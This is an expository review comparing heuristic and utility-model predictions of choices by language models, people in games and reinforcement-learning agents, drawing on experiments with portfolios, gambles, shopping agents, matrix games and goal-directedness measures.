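Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The formula then applies to the answer token given that reasoning, and the overall probability of a choice is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. Researchers estimate this probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. Ten answers from one model show how much that model's choices vary, but they are not equivalent to answers from ten people.

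### Changing the menu

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that answered without reasoning, among them GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on requirements that fixed utilities impose:

| Change to the menu | What fixed utilities require | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | The model favours it | 1.000 for all |
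| Three portfolios, compared in pairs | No circular preferences | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| The same portfolio as both A and B | Equal probabilities | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| A third portfolio, worse than both others | Unchanged odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Coin flips would score 0.5 on the second test. Gemma 4 scored 0.122 on the last test, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to turn an even choice into a 94% to 6% one. The label can decide between two nearly equal portfolios, though Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in a preference for one label when both options are identical. They averaged the two orders to remove this effect from the tests of dominance and circularity, but it can still affect the answer an investor gets by asking once, with the options in one order.

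High scores on the first two tests do not favour utility models over heuristics. An agent that always took the portfolio with the lowest risk would also respect dominance, and its choices would never form a cycle.

To predict choices between new portfolios, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. They estimated a β of 0.0031 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and 0.0114 for Ministral 3. If the riskier portfolio in their example had a standard deviation of 35% instead of 20%, these estimates would predict that Qwen picks it 73% of the time and Ministral 33%. The formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logits. That is a measure of fit, and the comparison did not include a heuristic.

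### Gambles in words and numbers

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether language models take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, as prospect theory predicts. He used GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning), some of which date from 2024. Each question offered three actions with the same expected value, such as a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2. The questions had two versions, one describing a chance to gain and the other a threat of loss.

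| Scenario | Chose the safe action, gain version | Chose the safe action, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The first two scenarios show the predicted pattern, the merger shows almost no effect, and the career scenario shows the opposite pattern. All the scenarios used the same numbers, so a utility model that receives only amounts and probabilities must make the same prediction for the coach and the job seeker. When Payne gave two of the language models the problems as bare mathematics, the framing effect disappeared.

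Replacing numerical probabilities with words can affect language models' choices. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) matched verbal expressions of uncertainty to probabilities by having models choose between the two, then substituted the expressions into the original gambles. The models' choices became less consistent and the fitted parameters changed. Even with numerical probabilities, prospect theory explained the choices unevenly, and did better for larger models.

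Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the choices of 20 models with those of 360 people and of an agent that always maximizes expected value. They varied the order of the two gambles, the framing and the explanation they asked for. They also presented each gamble either with stated probabilities or as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. The choices of reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematical problems, had correlations of 0.86 to 1.00 with those of the expected-value agent. For conversational models the correlations were below 0.5, and their choices depended heavily on order and framing.

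Ge and colleagues then fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory to part of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual choice rates.

| Leading models | Stated probabilities | Histories of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Four conversational models | 0.55 to 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.58 |

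Expected value comes close to predicting the reasoning models' choices without any fitted parameters, so prospect theory can add little. Prospect theory has no parameter for the order of the options, so it cannot predict the conversational models' choices when they depend on that order. Training may cause much of the difference. The correlation was 0.64 for the ordinary version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B and 1.00 for the version trained on mathematics. However, the study used only three base pairs of gambles, so it can't show how well the fitted parameters carry over to a wide range of new ones.

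Marks and Vollberg (2026) used simpler gambles in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, where models chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 bet with stakes of up to £12. Five of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the bet at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most models took the sure amount. Prospect theory best fitted the choices of eight models, partly because it captures this caution. But the estimates showed little loss aversion, with λ between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman found in people.

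A two-step rule could also describe the five models' choices. It takes the option with the higher expected value or, if there is a tie, the sure amount. The rule is lexicographic in form, but it isn't frugal, because its first step uses every payoff and probability. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports similar behavior in mid-2025 models in a betting task. They consistently picked the option with the highest expected return but hardly changed how much they bet as the risk changed.

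### Do coherent preferences guide behaviour?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) describes *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) and related work as finding that language models' repeated choices between two outcomes reveal coherent rankings of states of the world, including morally and politically loaded ones. Some of the rankings contain preferences that the developers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

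Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the measurement with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were lives saved among people of different religions or nationalities, lives saved among different animal species, and government policies. They fitted one utility per outcome. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

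This is strong evidence that the models rank outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence against heuristics, because Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti proved that a checklist of properties also produces a consistent ranking. A one-reason rule, such as saving the larger number of lives, might reproduce part of the 94.4%, so a fair comparison would have to include it.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the utilities predict anything beyond such choices. They asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. Each pair of prompts differed only in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. Judges who did not see the promised outcome picked the better text.

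| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With against without an appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The judges were language models, but they could detect better work when the prompt asked for it. The models also wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they did not simply ignore the sponsor. Someone who knew a model's utilities could therefore predict which of two outcomes it would choose next, but not how well it would write to bring one about.

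A defender of the utility account could reply that effort is a different kind of choice. A model might rank outcomes consistently but be unable to connect that ranking to the quality of a translation. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but results for task performance were mixed. On this evidence, the utilities predict some other decisions, but a forecaster has to check each kind separately.

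### What shopping agents respond to

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested how much the purpose of a purchase changes a model's trade-off between price and quality. They created 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of everyday products and gave them to 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A sentence before the question presented the purchase as either a pleasure, such as a treat after earning a small reward, or a practical errand, such as replacing a worn-out item. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often when the purchase was presented as a pleasure.

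In theory, such a shift occurs in human shoppers because a treat makes them give more weight to quality and less to price. Sun and colleagues estimated sensitivity to both for ten of the models and found this combination in only 26% of the pairings of a model with a type of sentence. In 12% both sensitivities moved the other way, and in the remaining 62% only one moved as predicted. Every model still responded to price and quality in the expected direction, so the choices were not erratic. A buyer who mentions a treat also gives an agent a sensible reason to pick the better jam. But the choices are hard to forecast because weights estimated from one kind of errand do not carry over to the next, and the direction of the change varies from model to model.

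Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had AI agents shop on a simulated website. Each agent opened the pages of two products and put one in the cart. The experiment covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. The researchers varied the order of the pages and added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" to one page. In some trials they gave both products the same rating, or the same rating and price. Thirty people did the same task in the version where ratings and prices were not matched.

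A cue's effect is how many percentage points it adds to a product's chance of being chosen. For people, the effects of page order, ratings, price and messages were all between 4 and 10 points. Most language model agents reacted far more strongly. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it viewed first. When ratings and prices were equal, it did so about 96% of the time, an effect of 93 points. A rule that it always picks the first product it views would predict its choices better than any utility model based on price and quality.

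For many other models, price mattered much more once the ratings were equal. Cherep and colleagues infer that agents use hierarchical decision rules, relying on ratings first and turning to price if the ratings tie. That would be a lexicographic rule. But a weighted sum with a softmax choice rule produces a similar pattern. Suppose an agent adds 4 points for the higher rating and 2 for the lower price, with θ = 1:

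| Effect, in percentage points | Strict lexicographic rule | Weighted sum | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 100 | 88 | 78 |
| Lower price, ratings differ | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Lower price, ratings equal | 100 | 76 | 83 |

When the ratings differ, they already make the choice nearly certain, so a lower price can change it only slightly. The weighted sum comes closer to o3 on all three effects, but some unmatched pairs may have had equal ratings, in which case a lexicographic agent would also choose by price.

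Varying the size of the price and rating differences between products distinguishes heuristics from utility models. A lexicographic agent picks the better-rated product however much it costs, while an agent that trades money against stars switches to the cheaper one at some price. When Cherep and colleagues varied the gaps for six models, even doubling the price had only a modest influence on the choice. They conclude that small differences trigger an almost all-or-nothing response. This suggests that the agents respond more to which product is cheaper than to how much cheaper it is, as they would if they used take-the-best or tallying. Sun and colleagues found more gradual responses. Doubling the relative price of the premium version cut its share by 15 points, and doubling its relative quality raised the share by 44.

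Instructions from the user can change which cues matter most. When models were told that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated their choices and the other cues had less effect. Expert recommendations dominated in the same way when models were told that the user valued them. This resembles a one-reason rule whose first reason comes from the prompt, although a weighted sum could produce the same pattern.

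Each agent in these experiments had only two products and had to buy one, so the results can't show whether agents screen products, as shoppers may do with phones. Agents choosing from a full catalogue may behave differently. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites work by Allouah and colleagues in which agents concentrated their purchases on a few products and a model update substantially shifted market shares. A rule or set of weights estimated for one version of a model may therefore fail to predict the next version's choices.

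### Two simple rules against a fitted model

Few studies appear to have directly compared how well named heuristics and a utility model predict language models' held-out choices. In one, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave four models, each with and without reasoning, choices between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute.

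For each language model, setting and topic, they fitted an additive model with a logit choice rule to the answers on 400 problems and used it to predict the answers on 100 others. They compared it with two rules that need no fitting. One adds up each option's attribute levels with equal weights, and the other, tallying, counts the attributes on which each option is better.

| Forecast | Held-out choices predicted |
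|---|---|
| Additive model with fitted weights | 80.4% |
| Equal weights | 69.2% |
| Counting the better attributes | 63.4% |

The fitted model clearly predicts better, and its accuracy may be close to the highest possible. When Freedman and Toni gave a language model the same problem twelve times, using different orders and repeated samples, any two answers agreed only 73% of the time. At that rate, a forecaster who predicts the same option all twelve times can be right at most about 84% of the time.

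Ties probably explain part of the rules' poor performance. If the levels are equally common, counting the better attributes gives a tie in 36% of such problems, and adding up the levels gives one in 25%. A tie leaves the prediction to chance, so a tie-breaker like the one in the Centaur case study could help.

Both rules also ignore which attribute matters most. Take-the-best uses that information, so it would be a stronger competitor if a language model chooses mainly by efficacy. Suppose one drug has high efficacy, low safety and low durability, another has medium efficacy, high safety and medium durability, and their adherence is equal. Take-the-best with efficacy first chooses the first drug, while both equal-weight rules choose the second. The fitted model can choose either, depending on its weights.

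Asking a language model for its reason is a poor substitute for fitting a model to its choices. Freedman and Toni had each language model name the attribute that mattered most to its choice, and this matched the attribute with the largest influence in the fitted model only 61% of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the fitted model's top attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the attribute the language model had named changed it 36% of the time.

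### A fuller contest

A better test would compare pairs of models that differ mainly in reasoning training, such as the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen or Olmo, and would also include fixed versions of the leading models at the time. Each model would answer both in a single token and after reasoning, because expected value may predict answers given after reasoning much better than single-token answers.

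The problems should be new, so that language models cannot repeat answers from published experiments, and many should be ones where heuristics and utility models predict different choices. One set would contain gambles, including pairs on either side of the priority heuristic's thresholds. Another would contain products with at least four attributes, where the most important attribute often favors a different product from the others. A third would offer 30 or more products at once, to test screening rules. Every problem would appear in each order and in several wordings, with and without an extra option that is plainly worse.

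The utility models would be expected value, CPT and an additive model. The heuristics would include take-the-best with an attribute order learned from the training choices, tallying with a tie-breaker, the priority heuristic and a rule that takes the first option. Recent work on human gambling offers more candidates. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) lists twelve parameter-free rules, and *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists eight, including one that considers only the option on the left. Each heuristic and utility model would need an error rate estimated from the same training choices, and a flexible machine-learning model would show how much of the variation in choices is predictable.

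The researchers would score predictions by their deviance on held-out choices, separately for new problems in a familiar wording, for new wordings and for the next version of the language model. They would also vary the number of training choices, say from 10 to 1,000. With 1,000 training choices in one wording, the fitted utility model should be hard to beat. Take-the-best would have its best chance on new wordings, because it requires only the order of the attributes to stay the same, while the additive model also requires the sizes of the weights to stay the same.

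## Do simple rules predict play in games better than equilibrium?

In a game, what a player earns depends on other players' choices as well as their own, so a forecaster has to assume something about what each player expects the others to do. Equilibrium models assume that these expectations are correct, while many simple rules ignore the other players' interests.

### One game and its predictions

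Suppose two players choose A, B or C at the same time. In each cell, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 47, 47 | 51, 44 | 28, 43 |
| You choose B | 44, 51 | 11, 11 | 43, 91 |
| You choose C | 43, 28 | 91, 43 | 11, 11 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, because each earns 47 and would earn 44 or 43 by switching. One player choosing B and the other C is also an equilibrium. The player with C earns 91 and would get at most 51 by switching, while the player with B earns 43 and would get at most 28. Every option is part of some equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out any individual player's choice in this game.

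Level-k models assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses C, the best reply to a random opponent, because its payoffs average 48.3, against 42 for A and 32.7 for B. A level-2 player expects C and replies with B, a level-3 player expects B and replies with C, and higher levels keep alternating between the two.

Quantal response applies the softmax rule to expected payoffs, so players sometimes make mistakes, but mistakes that lose more are rarer. With the sensitivity parameter, here called λ, set to 0.1 for illustration, a level-1 player chooses A 31% of the time, B 12% and C 57%. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds in this noisy way to the other's actual probabilities. If both players behave alike, each chooses A 36% of the time, B 23% and C 40%.

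Simple rules need less work. *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2019) analysed laboratory data that include this game. In the experiment, 51% of players chose A, 19% chose B and 30% chose C.

| Rule | Choice | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to uniform play (level 1) | C | 30% |
| Level 2 | B | 19% |
| Maximin: the option with the best worst payoff | A | 51% |
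| Largest payoff for yourself | C | 30% |
| Largest joint payoff | B or C | 19% or 30% |
| Best payoff if both choose the same | A | 51% |

This game makes maximin look better than it is, because Fudenberg and Liang chose it as one of nine games in which most players did not make the level-1 choice but a decision tree still predicted play correctly.

Best reply to uniform play is hard to classify as either a heuristic or a utility model. A player using it ignores the other player's payoffs, as a heuristic might, but adds up their own payoffs, as a utility model does.

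### Earning well and predicting well

Against the players in this experiment, C would have earned 42.5 points on average, A 42.1 and B 37.4. Best reply to uniform play would therefore have earned the most, but it matches only 30% of choices. Maximin would have earned slightly less and matches 51%.

The ranking by earnings also depends on who the opponents are. If everyone else were a level-1 player and chose C, C would earn only 11 and B would earn 43. *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds* (Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, 2020) examines how ten decision policies perform in one-shot games as the games' strategic properties and two classes of uncertainty vary. In a companion chapter, *Strategic uncertainty and incomplete information* (2019), a policy's performance also depends on the size of the game, how many payoffs are missing and how common each policy is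 among the opponents. Rules such as maximin and best reply to uniform play have an advantage when players don't know each other's payoffs, because these rules use only the player's own payoffs.

### People playing a game for the first time

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies. They estimated each model on nine tenths of the games and tested it on the rest. In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that every Nash equilibrium gives zero probability. They therefore added an error rate to the Nash equilibrium predictions. In games with several equilibria, they also scored the one that best matched the test data, which a forecaster could not know in advance.

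Even with this help, Nash equilibrium predicted significantly worse than the quantal level-k model in six of the ten data sets and in the pooled data. This model combines limited steps of reasoning with noisy responses. Models with only one of these parts did worse overall, and neither kind consistently beat the other.

In the related cognitive hierarchy model, players respond to a mixture of all the lower levels. Its developers had recommended assuming an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, but estimates from the pooled data were between 0.51 and 0.59. An average of 0.55 puts about 58% of players at level 0 and 32% at level 1. The 58% probably overstates how many people choose without thinking, because higher-level players in this model never make mistakes, so every error is attributed to level 0.

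Fudenberg and Liang set an easier test, measuring how often each rule correctly predicted the most popular of three options. They used 86 laboratory games, 200 games with random payoffs, and 200 that an algorithm selected because it predicted few people would make the level-1 choice.

| Prediction | Laboratory games | Random games | Selected games | All 486 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
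| Any option in a pure Nash equilibrium | 42% | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Level 1 | 72% | 87% | 36% | 64% |
| Level 1 with risk aversion | 79% | 92% | 38% | 68% |
| Decision tree | 77% | 86% | 67% | 70% |

The risk-averse version raises each payoff to a power below 1 before averaging. This one-parameter model predicted play better than the decision tree wherever the games had not been selected against it. With the exponent estimated from the laboratory games, 0.625, it still predicts C in the example above. It would predict A only if the exponent were below about 0.46.

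Players departed from level 1 most clearly when one equilibrium gave both players a higher payoff than any other. A rule that chooses this equilibrium when it exists and otherwise guesses was right in 65% of the selected games. It was right in only 56% of all 486 games, but it often succeeded where risk-averse level 1 failed. At least one of the two rules was right in 445 games, or 92%. This is a generous upper limit on how well the two could predict together, because when their predictions differ, they cover two of the three options.

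Fudenberg and Liang tested a lexicographic combination that uses the equilibrium if it exists and risk-averse level 1 otherwise. It predicted play correctly in 72% of all games, more than either rule alone, but did much worse than risk-averse level 1 in the laboratory games (52%) and the random games (71%). A model that learned from a game's features which of the two rules to use also did better than either alone. As with the adaptive toolbox, it is hard to know beforehand which rule applies.

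### Ninety thousand choices

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two options per player and no feedback between games. They predicted the share of people choosing each option in held-out games. They measured completeness on a scale from random choice to the best achievable forecast, using a neural network to set the upper limit.

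| Model | Typical error, in points | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 40.3 | 24% |
| Random choice | 29.6 | 0% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 16.4 | 76.5% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 14.8 | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise, risk aversion and beliefs about the other's noise | 13.5 | 86% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with the same additions | 13.5 | 86% |
| Neural network | 8.5 | 100% |

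Nash equilibrium has a larger error than random choice because it makes extreme forecasts without an error rate. The researchers calculated its completeness from explained variance alone. An equilibrium model that allows for mistakes, risk aversion and imperfect beliefs does as well as level 2. The results are therefore stronger evidence against perfect best replies than against equilibrium itself. Level 1 with noise and risk aversion does nearly as well as both, even though it ignores the other player's payoffs.

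Letting the amount of noise vary from game to game closed most of the remaining gap, and the best such model reached 97%. People were less consistent when the two players' largest possible payoffs were very unequal, and more consistent when an equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff.

### Simple rules at the bottom of the ladder

Level-k models usually assume that the least strategic players choose at random. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced this assumption with a weighted mixture of simple rules and tested it on the same 142 games. Four rules worked best together: maximin, the largest possible payoff, the best payoff if both players choose the same option, and the option that can lead to the most equal payoffs. Adding the largest joint payoff or minimax regret, which minimizes a player's largest possible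 regret, caused overfitting and worsened predictions of new games.

The four rules greatly improved the predictions of level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and its quantal version, although the researchers had chosen them only for their effect on the quantal version. Equality received by far the largest weight. But in a symmetric game like the example, every option can lead to equal payoffs, so equality favours none of them, while maximin and the same-choice rule both favour A.

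When Wright and Leyton-Brown's model also included how strongly each option satisfied each of the four rules, the estimated share of level-0 players rose from 37% to 65%. Much of what looks like reasoning about the opponent may therefore come from a mixture of rules that ignore the opponent's reasoning. But the mixture has fitted weights and noise, so it is much more complex than a single fast-and-frugal heuristic.

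### Language models in repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In repeated play, the players can follow rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, or grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then always defects.

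Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 always defected after another agent defected once, as the grim trigger strategy does. In the Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, it failed to follow the simple convention of taking turns. Its behaviour changed when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing.

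Grim trigger is both a simple rule and, in some versions of the game, an equilibrium strategy. With the payoffs above, two grim-trigger players have no reason to defect as long as the chance of another round is always at least one half. But if both know which round is the last, in equilibrium they both defect from the start.

Researchers estimate how common such rules are by listing candidate strategies and assuming that players sometimes depart from them. If people follow their strategy in 90% of rounds, choices that match tit-for-tat in nine rounds out of ten and grim trigger in six are 9³ = 729 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under grim trigger. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies this method, with six candidate strategies, to people facing an AI opponent. It classifies 55.6% of participants as grim-trigger players when they could communicate only before the game. When they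 could communicate repeatedly, that share was 43.2 points lower, and 40.1% were classified as always cooperating.

Such estimates describe the choices they come from, and how good they are depends on the opponent. Against someone who never defects, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation produce identical moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) avoids part of this problem by having every model play cooperation games against the same 13 fixed strategies. Cooperation differed between providers and generations of models, so forecasts of play may not carry over to new models either.

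### Programs that play rock-paper-scissors

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared rival predictors on held-out play. They used records of 411 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 computer opponents, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B play under matching conditions. Players gained 3 points for a win, lost 1 for a loss and got none for a tie.

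Four predictors each gave probabilities for the player's next move. The first, Nash equilibrium, gives each move a probability of one third. The second was a learning model from behavioural game theory, and the third was a neural network. The fourth came from AlphaEvolve, a system that used a language model to write and improve short programs, rewarding simplicity and accuracy on held-out data.

For every player type, all the other predictors beat equilibrium by a wide margin, and the evolved programs also beat the learning model. The programs matched the neural network at predicting people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it at predicting the other three language models.

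The programs are short, but they aren't frugal heuristics, since the simplest accurate ones keep running averages of what each move has earned and use the opponent's past moves to predict the next one. The program for people counts only how often the opponent has played each move. Those for the Gemini models also record which move came before, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger record. This fits the win rates, since these three models exploited the opponents' patterns sooner than people did. A program evolved for people predicted every language model significantly worse than the model's own program did, so rules taken from human players predict language models poorly. The researchers all worked at Google, which makes Gemini, and they offer the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide, not as proof.

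Equilibrium is a weak benchmark in this experiment because some of the computer opponents followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time. Random play earns about 0.67 points a round against them, while a player who has worked out the pattern earns at least 2.6, so a strong player should abandon equilibrium play. The comparison also left out win-stay lose-shift, a simple rule that researchers have observed in people playing this game.

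### When equilibrium predicts well

Equilibrium does best where simple rules make the same prediction. If one option pays more than another whatever the opponent does, its average, worst and best payoffs are all higher, so level 1, maximin and the largest-payoff rule agree with equilibrium in a two-option game. Zhu and colleagues compiled a collection in which at least one player had such an option in 87.5% of the game types, and they deliberately reduced the share of these games in their experiment. As with dominance between cities, such games raise every model's score and can't show which one is right.

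Equilibrium also predicts better when one equilibrium is clearly best for everyone, as in many of Fudenberg and Liang's selected games. Its accuracy also depends on who is playing. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's study, Nash equilibrium predicted unusually well on a data set from senior finance and accounting students.

Equilibrium should predict play better when both sides have had a long time to adapt to each other. A rock-paper-scissors player who favours one move loses to an opponent who notices, and only a player who picks all three moves at random with equal probability can't be exploited. The experiments on first-time play withhold feedback to prevent learning, so their results don't carry over to experienced players or to learning algorithms that set prices over thousands of rounds.

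Stronger reasoning should bring a language model's play closer to equilibrium in games that a player can solve by eliminating bad options. It may move play further from equilibrium against weak opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors, or in games with several equilibria, where a player cannot tell by calculation alone which one the other player expects.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would treat each simple rule as a separate model and estimate its error rate from the same training choices used to fit quantal response and level-k. The comparisons of first-time play above include maximin and the largest-payoff rule only as parts of larger models, if at all. The test should also measure each model's flexibility, as Fudenberg and Liang (2020) do for models of first-time play. People and language models should play the same new games, once each and without feedback, with the options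 shown in every order.

Some games should fall on each side of a rule's threshold. In the example, suppose the 28 that a player earns for choosing A against C becomes 12. Maximin still chooses A, because neither B nor C guarantees more than 11. If the 12 becomes 10, maximin no longer chooses A. A level-1 player with λ = 0.1 chooses A about 20% of the time in both cases, and the two rates differ by about one percentage point.

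## Do trained reinforcement-learning agents behave like rule-followers or maximizers?

Researchers have to infer a person's goals from their choices, but the designer of a reinforcement-learning agent specifies the objective as a reward, a number the agent receives after its actions. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The trained agent may still not maximize reward, because training shapes its policy, or mapping from situations to actions, only through the situations that come up in training.

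Suppose a designer always starts the agent in the centre of a square room and rewards it for reaching the top right corner. The trained agent might follow the same policy as a maximizer and take the shortest route from every square. It might come close to that policy but waste a few steps from some squares. Or it might follow the maximizer's policy only along one memorized route and move at random everywhere else. All three policies can earn the full reward in training.

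### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. A thermostat suits both explanations. It is a device that starts heating when the temperature drops below a setting, or an agent whose goal is to keep the temperature near that setting. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the distinction into a calculation. They treat a device as a table that links each situation to an action, and an agent as something that takes the best route to a goal, apart from errors. If both descriptions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

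P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

For example, a room of 7 by 7 squares has a balloon in the top right corner, which is the only possible goal. A triangle in the centre whose last move was down goes three squares right to the wall, then three squares up to the balloon.

On each of the first three moves, both right and up shorten the route, so a goal-seeker has a 1/2 chance of going right. After that, only moving up shortens it. If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of making six moves without an error averages 1/7. A goal-seeker therefore takes this path with probability (1/2)³ × 1/7 = 1/56.

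A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it. In a new situation, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. When a situation comes up again, the move made the first time has a probability of 2/5. The path contains five different situations, one of them twice, so its probability is (1/4)⁵ × 2/5 = 1/2,560.

| Path | Probability for an agent | Probability for a device | Odds |
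|---|---|---|---|
| Right to the wall, then up to the balloon | 1/56 | 1/2,560 | 46 to 1 for an agent |
| Twice around a block of four squares | 1/161,280 | 1/10,000 | 16 to 1 for a device |

Orseau and colleagues ran the test in a larger grid world with four balloons. A triangle that went straight to one balloon was almost certainly an agent, and one that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device. They still classified a triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

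The result depends on which devices the observer considers. The rule "go right until you hit a wall, then go up" produces the same six moves as seeking the balloon. If the observer considers only ten simple rules like this, all equally likely and each with an unknown error rate, a device produces the path with probability at least 1/10 × 1/7 = 1/70, and the odds in favor of an agent drop from 46 to 1 to at most 1.25 to 1. Observing the same path again would not help much, so the observer would have to move the balloon.

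### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a utility function predicts behaviour. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal chance, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Softmax turns the utility into a forecast, with the sensitivity set to whatever predicts the mouse best, which here is the value that gives an 80% chance of going to the cheese. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual move, minus the same figure for a coin flip:

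(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a model with negative sensitivity predicts its behavior perfectly.

For a mouse that always goes right, the cheese utility scores 0.69 as long as the cheese is always on the right. If the cheese is on the left half the time, no forecast based on that utility beats a coin flip, and the score falls to 0. A utility that rewards being at the right-hand end scores 0.69 in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the situations in which it is measured, and that an observer who doesn't think of the correct goal may get a misleadingly low score. They also advise against defining utility over the agent's own actions, since every deterministic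 policy would then get the maximum score.

A high score is not evidence against rule-following, because the score compares the agent with random choice. An agent that performs perfectly can also score low. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a 4-by-10 grid, optimal policies got lower scores when measured against the true reward, because success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal when more policies succeed.

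Neither test has been tried much beyond small worlds. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out this limit in Orseau and colleagues' experiments and tries to develop a measure for more complex environments, based partly on a policy's internal workings.

### Turning a network into a tree

The usual way to find a rule description of a large neural network is distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate the network. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) distils networks into forms such as linear formulas and decision trees. Small errors accumulate if the simpler model learns only from recorded actions. A tree that matches the network in 99% of situations has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of matching it for 100 steps in a row, and after a departure it may face situations that the recordings don't cover.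 *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) corrects this with DAgger, a method that lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, adds these records to the data and refits the tree.

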